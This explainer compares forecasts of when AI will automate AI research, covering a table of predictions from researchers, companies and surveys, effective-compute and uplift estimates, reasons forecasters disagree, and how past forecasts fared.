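Forecasts of "automated AI research" often concern different events. The forecasts below include those from a paper that 22 researchers published in September 2026 and from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. One of the surveys was a small pilot study with METR, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The "superforecasters" surveyed have excellent records in forecasting competitions but don't specialise in AI.

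| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research, then does nearly all of it | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 | Extends the trend in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index |
| Jakub Pachocki, November 2026 | AI produces an "avalanche" of advances in the first stage of training | Conceivably as soon as 2027 | Judgement, by analogy with mathematics |
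| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | Company target |
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | AI "takeoff", when AI research by AI rapidly speeds up progress | About two years later | Model with one forecaster's median assumptions |
| Paper by 22 researchers, September 2026 | AI could automate research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
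| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no person involved | About 60 per cent by the end of 2028 | Personal judgement |
| METR pilot, August 2025 | Progress becomes three times as fast | Before 2029: experts 20 per cent, superforecasters 8 per cent | Survey of 18 people |
| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | AI automates 99 per cent of AI research and development | About 2032 | Model with eight parameters |
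| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 | Median answers to a survey |

OpenAI's date is a target, not a prediction, though the company says it is "making strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express. Todd got the AI Futures Project figure from the default version of the group's model. It refers to takeoff, which comes after the automated coder in the group's sequence of milestones.

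The pilot study has the most carefully defined question. It uses effective compute, which combines growth in compute with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

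This test is very demanding because, if effective compute grew ninefold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow 9³ = 729-fold a year for two years. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast, but that estimate uses a different measure and baseline, so it doesn't mean they are almost two-thirds of the way to passing.

### Why do they disagree?

The longest and shortest forecasts mostly predict different events. AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 and still not outperform top professionals in every office job until much later. Law or management, for example, might require data that companies don't have. The Forecasting Research Institute's question requires success in every office job, so its median forecast of 2050 is weak evidence against an early date for automated AI research.

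Forecasters also disagree about whether progress on well-defined tasks will extend to research taste. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that leading AI researchers who expect recursive improvement within a few years often point to trends such as METR's time horizon. Sceptics reply that research ideas have no answer key to train a model on, and the time horizon can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure taste.

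Todd reports a common view that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an agent that has learned to plan and correct mistakes over weeks should also be able to do so over months. A reader of his essay objects that a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a large project for years. This seems like a good reason not to assume that every doubling of the time horizon is equally easy. But agents improve much faster than people do, so the comparison doesn't show that they will get stuck at the junior level.

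Estimates of current uplift cause another part of the disagreement. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 with Claude Mythos Preview, while Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure was around 1.6 and the AI Futures Project gave Todd a similar estimate. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, with compute unchanged, the two figures imply very different speeds for research:

4^0.55 = 2.14

1.6^0.55 = 1.30

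Todd gives labour less weight and gets about 1.2 from an uplift of 1.6. The choice between his rule and Greenblatt's matters much less than the estimate of uplift. In spring 2026, Todd thought existing trends would probably lead to an intelligence explosion in three or four years, but that an acceleration could bring it about in one or two.

In the pilot study, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration rose from 8 to 18 per cent when participants imagined that AI could outperform human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median stayed almost the same, at 20.5 per cent. Most of the original gap between the groups therefore seems to have come from disagreement about whether AI will gain this ability. Both groups thought that success on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would give them little information, because many participants already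 expected it by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The experts' median probabilities were above 18 per cent for every extreme event in the study, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving or doubling of global energy use in a year. The superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such events, whereas the experts generally assumed that the acceleration would bring artificial general intelligence. The study had only eight experts and ten superforecasters, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the size of the gap suggests a real disagreement.

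### How have earlier forecasts fared?

Recent forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the example of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In October 2025, he dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". His change of mind was about coding, so it doesn't show that he was wrong about everything else agents would need to do.

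Pachocki's expectations have moved in the same direction. In May 2025, he expected "substantial progress" on autonomous AI research by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*. He now thinks AI could conceivably make major discoveries about how to train models in 2027. He also thought that systems able to write software "almost autonomously" might arrive in 2025. The agents that translated Bun in May 2026 came close to doing so, though they had an existing program to copy.

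Todd was too cautious about the cause of Anthropic's progress. In spring 2026, he thought Claude Mythos Preview's high score was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's findings at Anthropic later counted against both explanations. Greenblatt also expected less acceleration in 2026 than METR found.

These examples don't show that the fastest current forecasts are right. People have recently underestimated how quickly AI would learn to write code and run experiments, but Good and Yudkowsky both gave dates for superhuman AI that have already passed. Their forecasts were about the complete replacement of human researchers, as are the boldest current ones. None of the forecast dates in the table has arrived yet.

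### What changed after METR's report?

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's November report led some experts to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly because he already expected rapid progress. He says the twofold acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

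The report is a good reason to expect faster progress on well-specified tasks than most forecasters expected in early 2026. It is a weaker reason to expect full automation within a year, because METR found that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress.

Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, depends heavily on which curve is used. A straight line through Anthropic's two published readings, about 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, reaches 90 per cent in late 2027, close to Todd's date for near-full automation. But the spread of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest in the middle. A logistic curve, which has this shape, reaches 90 per cent in early 2027 when drawn through the same two points.

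The next reading could help to distinguish between them. For February 2027, the straight line predicts 51 per cent and the logistic curve 92 per cent, while a figure near 30 per cent would suggest that Claude had already taken over most of the easier work. Even 92 per cent would not mean that AI was doing research alone, so forecasters should track at least as closely when any of Anthropic's work reaches level 5, where no person is involved.
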